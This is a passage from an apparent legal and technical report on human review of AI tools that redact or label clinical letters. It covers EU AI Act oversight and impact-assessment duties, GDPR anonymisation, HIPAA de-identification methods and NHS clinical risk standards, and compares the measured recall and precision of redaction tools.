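Under Article 26(11), a deployer must inform people when a system listed in Annex III makes or assists with decisions about them. This covers an emergency patient whose place in the queue depends on a coloured label, but not a patient whose clinic letter is labelled "possible heart failure", because that tool is high-risk as a medical device and not under Annex III. The difference is hard to justify from the patient's perspective, since both labels influence care. The hospital could tell both patients, and data protection law may require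 it to.

### The two-person check

Article 14(5) contains the Act's strictest oversight rule. The deployer may not act on an identification by the system unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Since redaction also concerns identifying details, one could read this as requiring two people to check every redacted letter.

The rule does not apply to redaction tools because it covers only the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, which concerns remote biometric identification. These systems identify people by comparing their face, voice or other bodily features with a database, typically from a distance and without their active involvement. A false match could lead to the arrest of the wrong person. A redaction tool finds and removes names that are already written in a letter. Even a tool that blurs faces in clinical photographs only has to find a face, not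 identify the person.

Hospitals can still use two reviewers, as the Stanford SHIELD team did, but they should record this as their own policy, not as a duty under Article 14(5).

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before first using a high-risk system, some deployers must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 applies this requirement to bodies governed by public law and private organisations that provide public services, if they deploy almost any system listed in Annex III. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk or set prices for individuals' life or health insurance.

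A public hospital must therefore carry out the assessment for its triage label, as must a private hospital that runs an emergency department as a public service. A heart clinic does not have to carry it out if its labelling tool is high-risk only as a medical device. The hospital in case A does not have to either, though it may well need a data protection impact assessment.

The assessment has to describe:

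- the process in which the hospital will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how the hospital will carry out human oversight;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

In the oversight part of a plan, "A clinician reviews all outputs" is too vague to check. A useful entry would state which role can change a colour on each shift, how many patients one nurse handles and who can switch the tool off.

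After the assessment, the hospital must send the results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the Commission's AI Office has to develop. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but it must update anything that has changed. Under the July amendment, a hospital that has already covered a point in its data protection impact assessment can now refer to the relevant section or copy it across.

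### Duties the Commission can limit for medical devices

Device manufacturers already work under detailed safety law. Article 2(13), added by the July amendment, lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements that such law already matches, provided the limits do not reduce the overall level of protection. The amendment's recitals give duplication as one reason for this power.

The Commission's power to limit requirements covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the provider's duties on instructions and oversight. It does not cover Articles 26 and 27, so even if the Commission limits Article 14 for a tool that applies heart-failure labels, the hospital still has to assign competent people, monitor the tool and suspend it when necessary. The power also does not cover a triage tool that is high-risk only under Annex III.

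It is unclear how far the Commission will go. EU device law already requires manufacturers to reduce errors caused by poor ergonomics and to consider the training of intended users. These requirements overlap with the AI Act's duty to make outputs interpretable. Device law has no express rule on automation bias, so the case that it gives equal protection looks weaker on that point.

### What "effectively overseen" demands

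The Act does not define "effectively", and scholars disagree about how much the word requires. Suppose the nurses in an emergency department can change any of the tool's colour labels with one click, but over six months they correct only nine of its 200 serious errors. Whether the provider complied with Article 14 depends on how "effectively" is interpreted.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of the penalties that courts would enforce, supports a narrow reading of Article 14, under which a person must be able to override the system but need not be present. The wording fits this reading, because Article 14 requires that people be "enabled" to do five things, not that they do them well. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds only one explicit oversight obligation for deployers, which is to put competent people with enough authority in charge of oversight, and places the more prescriptive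 requirements on providers. On the narrow reading, the provider of the triage tool probably complied, since the nurses could have corrected all 200 errors.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that the standard of effective oversight requires more than having a person in the process. Melanie Fink's commentary on Article 14, as summarised by Leiden University (2026), groups the requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Nurses who miss 191 errors may lack any of these. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with systems that carry out tasks on their own, concludes that if reacting to a system's behaviour is not effective enough, the provider must also build in ways to oversee it in advance.

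Neither camp reads Article 14 as requiring a person to approve every output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* defines an overseer as someone who can intervene without taking part in each decision, and a well-run arrangement of this kind may protect people better than having a person sign off on every case. A hospital that reviews samples and can stop the run does not breach Article 14 just because no one approves each output.

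On the triage example, the demanding reading seems better. The word "effectively" would add nothing if a working button were enough, and under Article 14(2) oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risk. But the narrow reading is right that Article 14 regulates design, and a provider cannot be responsible for every hospital's rota. A fair test would be whether competent staff can catch the errors that matter when working in the conditions the instructions specify. If they can, but the hospital did not provide those conditions, the failure falls under Article 26.

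That test still has no pass mark. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* expects methods to range from checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works in a given setting. A provider could give each of twenty nurses a hundred notes containing ten wrong colours and find that they catch seven on average. The Act does not specify whether seven is enough, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* points out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Ordinary logs will not settle the question either. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the duty to record events and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. The courts have had no breach to rule on because the duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

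### Standards

Harmonised standards could supply some of the missing detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they translate legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show by other means that their system meets those requirements.

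CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reports that the two European standards bodies published the quality-management standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. The Official Journal listed it in October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It deals with how a provider runs its organisation. The standard on human oversight, EN 18229-3, is less advanced. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the entry for it from the German standards body DIN, records a draft dated 7 August and a public enquiry that ended on 7 October.

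The contents list that DIN published suggests the draft is fairly demanding. It has a clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, which goes further than the wording of Article 14(4). Other clauses cover overloaded overseers, the time available to react, and cases where nobody could intervene in real time. The draft also sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review would suit case A, where the hospital can hold a batch for weeks before release, but not a triage label that staff act on within minutes.

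*AI trustworthiness framework*, a page by the British standards body BSI, describes the standard as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and not for any particular sector. The standard will not give a hospital a staffing formula for its records office, but it may help indirectly. The German engineering association VDE, describing an earlier plan that combined oversight with logging and transparency, expected the instructions for use to set out the competence overseers need, which a hospital could use to recruit and train staff.

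The final text may be published with known weaknesses. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to speed up delayed AI standards, the two bodies decided in 2025 to let a draft skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and to leave any comments for the next version. If they do this for the oversight standard, a clause that a hospital association objected to in September could be published unchanged. On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

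## Data protection and clinical governance duties that apply to every tool

Data protection law applies to a redaction or labelling tool whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if the tool processes personal data. A clinic letter is personal data when the tool opens it, whatever the tool outputs. The same duties apply even to a plain word search, which is not AI. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so most of these duties also bind the practice in Leeds.

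Under the GDPR, the controller (the hospital in case A, the practice in case B) is responsible for the result and must choose checks strong enough to support it. The GDPR does not require a person to read every letter.

### What the GDPR requires of the controller

Removing names from a letter is itself processing, so the hospital needs a legal basis for it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, covers this in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, anonymising health data requires a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exemption under Article 9, which gives health data extra protection. The hospital can presume that its existing basis covers the redaction if it belongs to the same activity and serves the same purpose. Treating patients and supplying researchers are different purposes.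 Article 5 treats research as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards, but the hospital should still write down its reasoning for case A.

The accountability principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to follow the regulation's other principles and be able to show that it does. The supplier's own figures are not enough to show this, so someone at the hospital has to test the tool on local records, look at the errors and decide whether they are acceptable. The EDPB expects controllers to document both the anonymisation and the tests of its result, and to keep the documents afterwards.

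The accuracy principle matters most for labels. If a letter reads "no history of alcohol dependence" and the tool labels it "alcohol dependence", the practice holds inaccurate personal data, and the patient can demand a correction under Article 16 of the GDPR. The same principle applies if a language model adds a false injury while rewriting a letter, as long as the patient is still identifiable. If the letter is truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies, and the false injury is only an error in the research data.

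Article 25 requires data protection by design from the moment the controller plans the processing. In case A, the most effective measure may be to share less. If the researchers only want drug doses, the hospital can leave out the paragraph about the patient's family and job, so no tool has to find the identifiers in it. In case B, the practice can set the software to keep new documents hidden if the screening tool fails to run. People have to make these choices before any reviewer sees an output.

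The security duty in Article 32 covers the tool as well as the finished data. A redaction tool may create a list of every name it has found, which a thief could use more easily than the letters themselves. Reviewers also need access to the originals, so adding reviewers increases the number of people who can see them. Article 32 also requires a process for regularly testing whether security measures work, which gives the hospital a legal reason to keep checking the tool after a successful launch.

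A supplier that runs the tool on its own servers is normally a processor, meaning that it handles the data on the hospital's behalf. The contract must then require it to use the data only as the hospital's documented instructions allow. If the supplier keeps the letters to train its next product, it is using them for its own purpose and needs its own legal basis.

### The data protection impact assessment

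Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Its examples include large-scale processing of health data, and 100,000 clinic letters clearly qualify. Case B is less clear for a very small practice, because Recital 91 does not treat one doctor's patient records as large-scale. But a practice that relies on new software to keep a safeguarding letter from an abuser would be unwise to skip the assessment for that reason.

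The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to reduce those risks. For a redaction tool, a useful description would follow one letter from the scanner to the researcher and mark each point where a copy exists. The risk section should cover missed identifiers and over-redaction separately, because a measure that reduces one often increases the other.

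The measures should include human review, described as specifically as in a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act. For case B, the description might state that a trained member of staff decides on every flag, that a second person rereads some unflagged documents each week, and that the practice will stop opening new entries if that person finds a missed safeguarding letter.

The controller must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and, where appropriate, the views of the people affected. Patients who have lived with a controlling partner may well know risks that a software team would not think of. If the risk remains high after the planned measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before starting. The controller must also review the assessment when the risk changes, for example because the supplier has replaced the model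 inside the tool.

### Does Article 22 apply?

Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. If such a decision uses health data, the controller needs the person's explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

Case A falls outside Article 22 because blacking out a name is not a decision about the patient, and people decide whether to release the dataset. A missed name can still cause serious harm, but the harm comes from the disclosure, which the security duty covers.

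Case B is harder because the answer depends on which entries the software hides with nobody involved. The patient can no longer read those entries online, but can still formally request a copy. Hiding a remark about a cousin's phone call would therefore hardly have a significant effect, but hiding a letter that the patient needs to challenge a refusal of benefits could. The practice can't know in advance which entries the tool will hide.

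NHS England requires a person to decide on every shortlisted item, which takes those items outside Article 22 if the person really decides. Under the European regulators' guidance on automated decisions, that person should have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and a token gesture is not enough. The EU Court of Justice reasoned similarly about credit scoring in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, holding that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a receptionist who accepts 300 flags in ten minutes has probably left the decision to the software.

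Entries the tool does not flag raise a different problem, because they become visible without anyone having looked at them. The effect on a child named in a missed safeguarding letter could be very significant. The practice could reply that people chose to open records by default, and that the tool only proposes exceptions to that choice. This seems the better reading, though it is arguable. Either way, the practice's security duty requires it to look for missed entries.

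In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These relax the rules for most personal data but keep tight limits on significant decisions that use health data. The test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". The conclusion for the practice in Leeds is much the same.

### How the legal status of the output sets the standard of review

A reviewer needs to know whether the hospital treats the redacted letters as personal data or claims that they are legally anonymous. If they are still personal data, redaction is one safeguard among several, and a missed surname is an error to correct. If the hospital claims that they are anonymous, a missed surname can make that claim false.

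Pseudonymised data can be personal data for one holder but not for another, as the Court of Justice confirmed in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form without telling the people who wrote them. The court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, according to the CJEU's press release *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). If pseudonymisation prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data are not personal for that recipient.

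The SRB still lost on its duty to inform people. That duty arises when the controller collects the data, so the judges assessed it from the point of view of the SRB, which could identify the authors. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in identical terms.

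In case A, the letters remain personal data for the hospital as long as it holds the originals and can match them to the copies. In a similar example from the EDPB, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The excerpts alone do not identify anyone, the institute chooses its own purposes and methods, and it never sends the data back. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute then depends on what the institute could do with them. If the institute were working on the hospital's behalf, the data would be judged from the hospital's point of view and would be personal for both. Either way, when the hospital tells patients who receives their data, it cannot omit the researchers just because the researchers will not know who the patients are.

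The *SRB* ruling also affects whose details a reviewer looks for. The judges held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who expresses it. A consultant's view that a colleague missed a fracture therefore relates to the consultant, as well as to the patient and the colleague.

#### What a claim of anonymity requires

A dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. According to the EDPB, a dataset that mixes anonymous and personal records counts entirely as personal data unless the holder treats the two parts separately. One identifiable patient among 100,000 letters is therefore enough to bring the whole batch under the GDPR.

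Removing every name does not settle the matter either. The EDPB sets three tests, and data that pass all of them can safely count as anonymous:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no unique combination of details relating to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record with information about the same person held elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about a particular person, beyond what general knowledge would suggest.

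Most clinic letters will fail the first test, because few patients share the same illnesses, dates, drugs and family history. The hospital must then examine whether someone could use the unique record, perhaps with other information, to single out the patient, because failing the first test doesn't automatically make a letter personal data. The answer depends on who might get hold of the letters. The EDPB's examples include rogue employees, neighbours, journalists and criminals.

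In its guidelines, the EDPB cautions against arguing that nobody would want to identify the patients, since motives change and people also identify others by accident. A contract that bans re-identification can support technical measures but does not count as a legal prohibition. The EDPB also expects AI agents to reduce the cost of gathering and combining scattered information, and recommends reassessing the risk of re-identification periodically.

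A person who reads one redacted letter cannot certify that the patient is unidentifiable, because even if the letter looks clean, a local newspaper report may contain the missing name. Checking this requires someone to consider the whole dataset, search for outside information and try to identify people.

#### The word "de-identified"

Patients may take "de-identified" as a promise that nobody can identify them. The EDPB tells controllers not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

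In England, researchers trained an AI model called Foresight on NHS records that they described as de-identified. The campaign group medConfidential objects in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the records remained personal data, and reports that the researchers and the regulator agree. A hospital reviewer should therefore find out whether records are legally personal data before deciding how much a missed identifier matters.

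#### Draft guidance and proposed amendments

The anonymisation guidelines are not final. Their consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The board had planned to cover pseudonymisation in the same document, but it issued that part separately as Guidelines 01/2025 and consulted on it until 28 February 2025 (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025, *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*). Under those guidelines, the controller should define the group of people who must not be able to link the data to a patient. This is useful for case A, because nearby researchers may know far more about local patients than researchers abroad do. However, the pseudonymisation draft predates *EDPS v SRB*, so it is safer to follow the ruling where the two differ.

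In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one on AI. The proposal would add to the definition of personal data that information is not personal for an organisation with no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. It would also reword Article 22 and introduce common EU lists and a template for impact assessments. In February 2026, the board and the EDPS urged lawmakers to drop the new definition. The proposal does not seem to have been adopted, so hospitals should work from the current GDPR.

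The proposed definition would go further than *EDPS v SRB*, because a later recipient's ability to identify people would not by itself make the data personal for the sender. The EDPB reads the case law to mean that data do become personal for the sender if it is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who may be able to identify the people. The change matters for case A because an institute that could not identify patients would have less reason to examine whether its partners could.

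### Reuse under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/327, sets up a common system for reusing health data. Most of its rules on research and other secondary uses apply from 26 March 2029. From then on, a researcher who wants the letters in case A will generally apply to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state must designate.

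Staff at the access body assess the purpose, the data requested and the planned safeguards, then decide whether to issue a permit. They must provide anonymous data if that is enough for the purpose. If the researcher shows that it is not, they can provide pseudonymised data, but the researcher must not have the means to reverse the pseudonyms and must not try to identify anyone.

The hospital, as the data holder, must describe its datasets and supply the requested data, normally within three months. The Regulation lists preparing, pseudonymising and anonymising data among the access body's tasks, but a hospital knows its own letters and may well run the redaction tool before handing them over. The two organisations should therefore agree in writing who checks the result, or each may assume the other has done it.

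Patients can opt out of secondary use of their data. Somebody has to remove the letters of patients who have opted out before the tool strips out the record numbers, because afterwards it may be impossible to tell whose letters they are.

Researchers will work with the data in a secure processing environment. The access body must review anything they ask to download, so that only non-personal data leave the environment. A table or a trained model can reveal a patient even if nobody copies out a patient's letter. medConfidential argues that a large model should not leave such an environment, because nobody can check what patient data it contains.

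The Regulation also strengthens patients' right to see their own records online, in stages from 2029. Member states may delay access for a limited time to protect a patient, for example until a doctor can explain a serious diagnosis. A practice in Dublin that uses sensitivity labels will have to fit them within whatever exceptions Irish law allows.

### The two HIPAA methods

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to "covered entities", such as most hospitals and health insurers. The rule offers two standards for de-identifying health information, and data that meet either one fall outside it.

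Under Safe Harbor, the hospital must remove 18 types of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, record numbers, ages over 89 and all parts of a date except the year. The hospital must also remove most locations smaller than a state, but it may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Finally, it must have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient.

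The knowledge condition calls for judgement, even though the list looks mechanical. Guidance from the US health department gives the example of a patient whose record lists the occupation "former president of the State University". A tool that searches only for names and numbers would miss this. A reviewer who notices it needs the power to remove it or withhold the record, because the hospital can no longer plausibly claim not to know.

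Safe Harbor does not allow for even a small error rate, so it does not suit AI tools well. If a tool finds 99.5% of phone numbers, the records that still contain the other 0.5% do not meet the standard.

Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable knowledge and experience of statistical and scientific methods must determine that the risk of identification is "very small", and must document the methods and results. The expert considers what the expected recipient could do with the data and other reasonably available information. The rule sets no numerical threshold for risk, and the expert does not need a particular degree. For redacted free text, the expert would have to estimate how many identifiers remain, how revealing they are and who will receive the letters.

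Neither method makes data anonymous under the GDPR. Safe Harbor falls especially short because its list does not cover the doctors who treated the patient. In the hospital reports that Kuo and colleagues studied, nearly all the names belonged to health professionals. A US hospital could leave many of these names in place under Safe Harbor, but in the EU they are the professionals' personal data.

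### UK guidance on anonymisation

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its guidance on anonymisation in March 2025. Under this guidance, data can be anonymous if the risk of identification is sufficiently remote in the circumstances, even if it is not zero. Like the Court of Justice, the ICO recognises that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another.

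Its best-known tool is the motivated intruder test. The tester imagines, or plays, a reasonably competent person who wants to identify somebody in the data. This person can search the internet, use libraries and public records, and ask around, but has no specialist hacking skills and does not commit burglary. In case A, a member of staff could spend an afternoon trying to name the patients in some redacted letters, and might identify the vet in the small village within five minutes. Some recipients will know more than this intruder, so the hospital should also consider what those recipients could find out.

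### The NHS clinical risk standards

Two NHS standards in England deal with harm to patients from health IT. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the health organisation that deploys the product. Both have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2 date from 2018. NHS England has since been reviewing both, so a contract should name the version that applies on the day of signing.

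The standards require each organisation to identify hazards, estimate how likely and how serious they are, reduce them, and record the result in a hazard log and a safety case. A suitably trained clinician must approve this work. The manufacturer's assessment does not replace the local one. For instance, the manufacturer may know how often its tool misses a safeguarding letter, but only the practice knows whether anyone reads incoming letters before they go online.

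The standards cover products that provide electronic information for health or social care. The labelling tool in case B very probably falls within them, because it controls what patients can read in a live record. Its hazard log should include both missed and unnecessary flags, because a missed flag may let an abuser read what the patient told a doctor, and an unnecessary one may hide a letter asking the patient to book an urgent scan.

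The redaction tool in case A probably falls outside the standards, since nobody will use the researchers' copy to treat a patient. This changes if the redacted text returns to the clinical record or feeds a tool that clinicians use. A hospital should record why it thinks the standards do not apply, and revisit the decision if someone finds a new use for the letters.

The standards can apply to tools that are not medical devices. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, recently issued guidance on software that listens to consultations. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the MHRA does not regulate products intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. But other clinicians will rely on the codes in the record,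 so the risk standards remain relevant and the reviewing clinician has to check the codes properly.

### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on future rules. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and reported on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the public broadly supported AI in healthcare provided there were strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight and openness about its use.

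The Commission recommended introducing new AI devices in stages, under close supervision at first, and monitoring them for as long as they are in use. It also proposed that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators share responsibility, each with distinct duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a healthcare provider should set out the risk controls that each side promises. HTN reports the Commission's concern that frontline staff might otherwise be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

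This concern applies to labelling tools because a supplier can leave all the human review to the practice. Under the Commission's approach, the contract would also cover what the supplier does to make that review possible, such as reporting a fall in performance.

The Commission recommended an "AI readiness toolbox" to help local organisations judge whether they are ready to deploy a product and what governance and risk controls they need. Providers would share their own methods and could use a collection of other organisations' practices.

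The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). None is law yet. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026, a consultation on classification in 2027 and a full roadmap by spring 2027. Most of this work concerns medical devices, so it will not directly apply to a tool that only redacts letters for research. A hospital could still use the contract terms and readiness checks for such a tool.

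### Duties and the human acts they require

The GDPR rows apply in the EU and, with small differences, in the UK. The last row is a recommendation.

| Duty | Who bears it | Human act |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability (GDPR) | Controller | Test the tool on local records, decide whether its errors are acceptable and record why |
| Accuracy (GDPR) | Controller | Correct wrong labels and altered text |
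| Data protection by design (GDPR) | Controller | Decide what to leave out and what happens when the tool fails |
| Security (GDPR) | Controller, and the supplier if it is a processor | Limit access to originals and keep testing for misses |
| Impact assessment (GDPR) | Controller | Assess the risks before use, specify the checks and revisit them after changes |
| Limits on automated decisions (GDPR) | Controller, in case B | Make a real decision on each flag, with authority to reject it |
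| Claim that data are anonymous (GDPR) | Whoever relies on the claim | Try to identify people across the dataset and record the result |
| Secondary use (Health Data Space, mostly from 2029) | Health data access body, with the hospital as data holder | Decide on the permit and format, prepare the data and review downloads |
| Safe Harbor (HIPAA) | US covered entity | Confirm that listed identifiers are gone and act on any other known clue |
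| Expert Determination (HIPAA) | US covered entity, through an expert | Judge whether the risk is very small and document the analysis |
| DCB0129 (England) | Manufacturer | Have a trained clinician approve the product's safety case |
| DCB0160 (England) | Deploying health organisation | Have a trained clinician approve the assessment of local hazards |
| Shared responsibility (National Commission) | Manufacturer and healthcare provider | Agree in the contract who controls which risk |

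## How accurate the tools and human reviewers are

In recent tests, the better redaction tools found roughly 95% to 99% of the identifiers in clinical text, close to what one careful clinician finds working alone. These averages can be misleading because a tool has many chances to miss something in a long letter. The same tool may also do much worse in another hospital, or on patients whose names are unlike those in its training data.

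### How researchers count errors

Researchers test a tool by running it on notes in which people have already marked every identifier they could find, often called a gold standard, and comparing the results. If a letter contains 20 identifiers and the tool flags 24 items, 19 of them correctly, its recall is 19 out of 20, or 95%, and its precision is 19 out of 24, or 79%. Many papers combine the two into an F1 score, which gives them equal weight. Few hospitals would weight them equally, since a missed surname usually matters more than a needlessly deleted word.

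Accuracy, the share of all words that a tool handles correctly, is almost useless for judging redaction tools because identifiers are rare. They made up about 5% of the text in the referral letters that Aghakasiri and colleagues used, so a tool that removed nothing would have been about 95% accurate.

Precision also drops when the text to be redacted is rare. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* describes a test on 5,042 reports of suspected side effects from the UK's Yellow Card scheme. The tool wrongly flagged 0.05% of ordinary words, but those words outnumbered the names by more than a thousand to one, so only 55% of its flags were names. A tool with low precision can still remove little text by mistake. One version of Burkin's system had a precision of 54% on nursing notes but removed less than 1% of the text that should have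 stayed.

Researchers also disagree about when a tool has found an identifier. Burkin accepts any overlap, so masking "Smith" in "Mary Smith" counts as a success. Posada and colleagues require the tool to cover 80% of the identifier's characters. Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026) use the strictest rule. In *Morpheus*, their test of a Greek redaction system of the same name, a single leftover word of a hospital's name counts as a miss. Two tools with 96% recall may therefore perform differently if they were tested under different rules.

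### From missed identifiers to affected letters

Recall is measured per identifier, but hospitals release whole letters. If a tool finds each identifier with probability *r*, and its misses are independent, the chance that a letter with *n* identifiers still contains at least one after redaction is 1 − *r*ⁿ. At 99% recall and 20 identifiers per letter, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In case A, about 18,000 of the 100,000 letters would still contain an identifier.

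| Recall | 10 identifiers a letter | 20 identifiers a letter | 50 identifiers a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% of letters keep at least one | 64% | 92% |
| 99% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Misses are rarely fully independent. A tool that does not recognise a patient's nickname will probably miss it every time it appears in the letter. When misses cluster like this, fewer letters are affected than the formula predicts, but each affected letter reveals more.

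The formula's estimate can still be close to the actual rate. The 500 notes in the *Morpheus* test held about 16 identifiers each, and the system removed 96.6% of them. The formula predicts that 42% of notes would keep at least one identifier, and 210 notes (42.0%) did.

That figure includes details that identify the hospital as well as those linked to the patient. Of the 271 remaining identifiers, 199 were the name or address of a hospital, nearly always from the letterhead. Some 52 notes kept something linked to the patient, usually a vague date or a fragment of the home address. Only three of these kept a complete detail, which was a relative's phone number in two notes and a surname in the other. No patient's own full name, date of birth, phone number or record number survived. From this one test, a supplier could truthfully advertise a failure rate of 42%, 10% or 0.6%, so a hospital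 should ask which kinds of identifier a figure includes.

Accuracy also depends on the type of document. Burkin's nursing notes held fewer than one identifier each on average, and the version of the system tuned for recall missed 10 identifiers in 1,307 notes. The discharge summaries held about 59 each, and the same version missed 1,371 in 494 summaries, nearly three per document. Aghakasiri and colleagues found that the F1 scores of three tools fell by 5% to 25% as the text grew longer.

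### Results on real and synthetic notes

Real notes with their original identifiers make the most convincing test, but privacy rules usually stop researchers from sharing them. Kuo and colleagues had 3,650 such records from an Oxford hospital group, all radiology and histopathology reports. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, used 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. ("PHI" is the US term for protected health information.)

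Other researchers keep the real clinical text but replace the identifiers with invented ones, as in Burkin's nursing notes and SHIELD, Posada and colleagues' dataset of 1,381 Stanford notes. An earlier project had blanked out the identifiers in Burkin's discharge summaries, and Burkin filled the gaps with generated ones. A language model wrote the full text of the *Morpheus* notes to match the layouts of real Greek hospital documents.

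| Test | Text | Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues | Real, original identifiers | Microsoft Azure's de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| Kuo and colleagues | Real, original identifiers | GPT-4 with ten examples | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| Palacios and colleagues | Real, original identifiers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Palacios and colleagues | Real, original identifiers | OpenMed, a trained recogniser | 80.1% | 69.4% |
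| Posada and colleagues | Real, invented identifiers | Small model that runs locally | 88% | 89% |
| Burkin, nursing notes | Real, invented identifiers | Layered system tuned for recall | 98.9% | 54.3% |
| Burkin, nursing notes | Real, invented identifiers | Layered system tuned for precision | 96.5% | 83.2% |
| Burkin, discharge summaries | Partly synthetic | Layered system tuned for recall | 95.3% | 95.9% |
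| Rorris and colleagues | Synthetic | Morpheus | 96.6% | Not reported |

Burkin's layered system runs several detectors on each note and masks whatever any of them finds. In development tests, the language model alone found 95.6% of identifiers and a trained recogniser alone found 87.0%. Together they found 98.7%, because the recogniser caught most of the place names that the language model had missed. The combination also produced many more false alarms, which lowered precision from 88% for the language model alone to 57%.

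Newer methods do not always perform better than older ones. Burkin also ran deid, a program based on dictionaries and patterns that Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008) described in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*. On the nursing notes, deid found 97.3% of identifiers, and no version of the layered system did significantly better. Deid had an advantage because its makers had developed it on those notes and given it lists of local names. A hospital with good local lists should therefore test a program that uses them before paying for a larger system.

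Synthetic text can make a tool look better than it is. In Burkin's comparison, a trained model called the Stanford/Penn de-identifier found 99.7% of identifiers in search queries written by a language model and 96.1% in the nursing notes. It found only 73.8% in the discharge summaries, mainly because it missed most of the names that Burkin put into unlabelled gaps. Rorris and colleagues acknowledge that performance on synthetic notes can overstate performance on real ones. They also fed the text directly into Morpheus, so their result does not include scanning errors.

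Morpheus's second layer scans the finished text and flags suspicious notes for a person to review. It looks only for items with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers and postcodes. Seven of the 271 surviving identifiers were of those types, and the scan flagged two of them. Both were relatives' phone numbers, which were among the most serious misses. Staff relying on these flags to find real misses would have been led to two of the 210 affected notes. Rorris and colleagues did not measure how well people reviewed the flagged notes.

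### Which identifiers the tools miss

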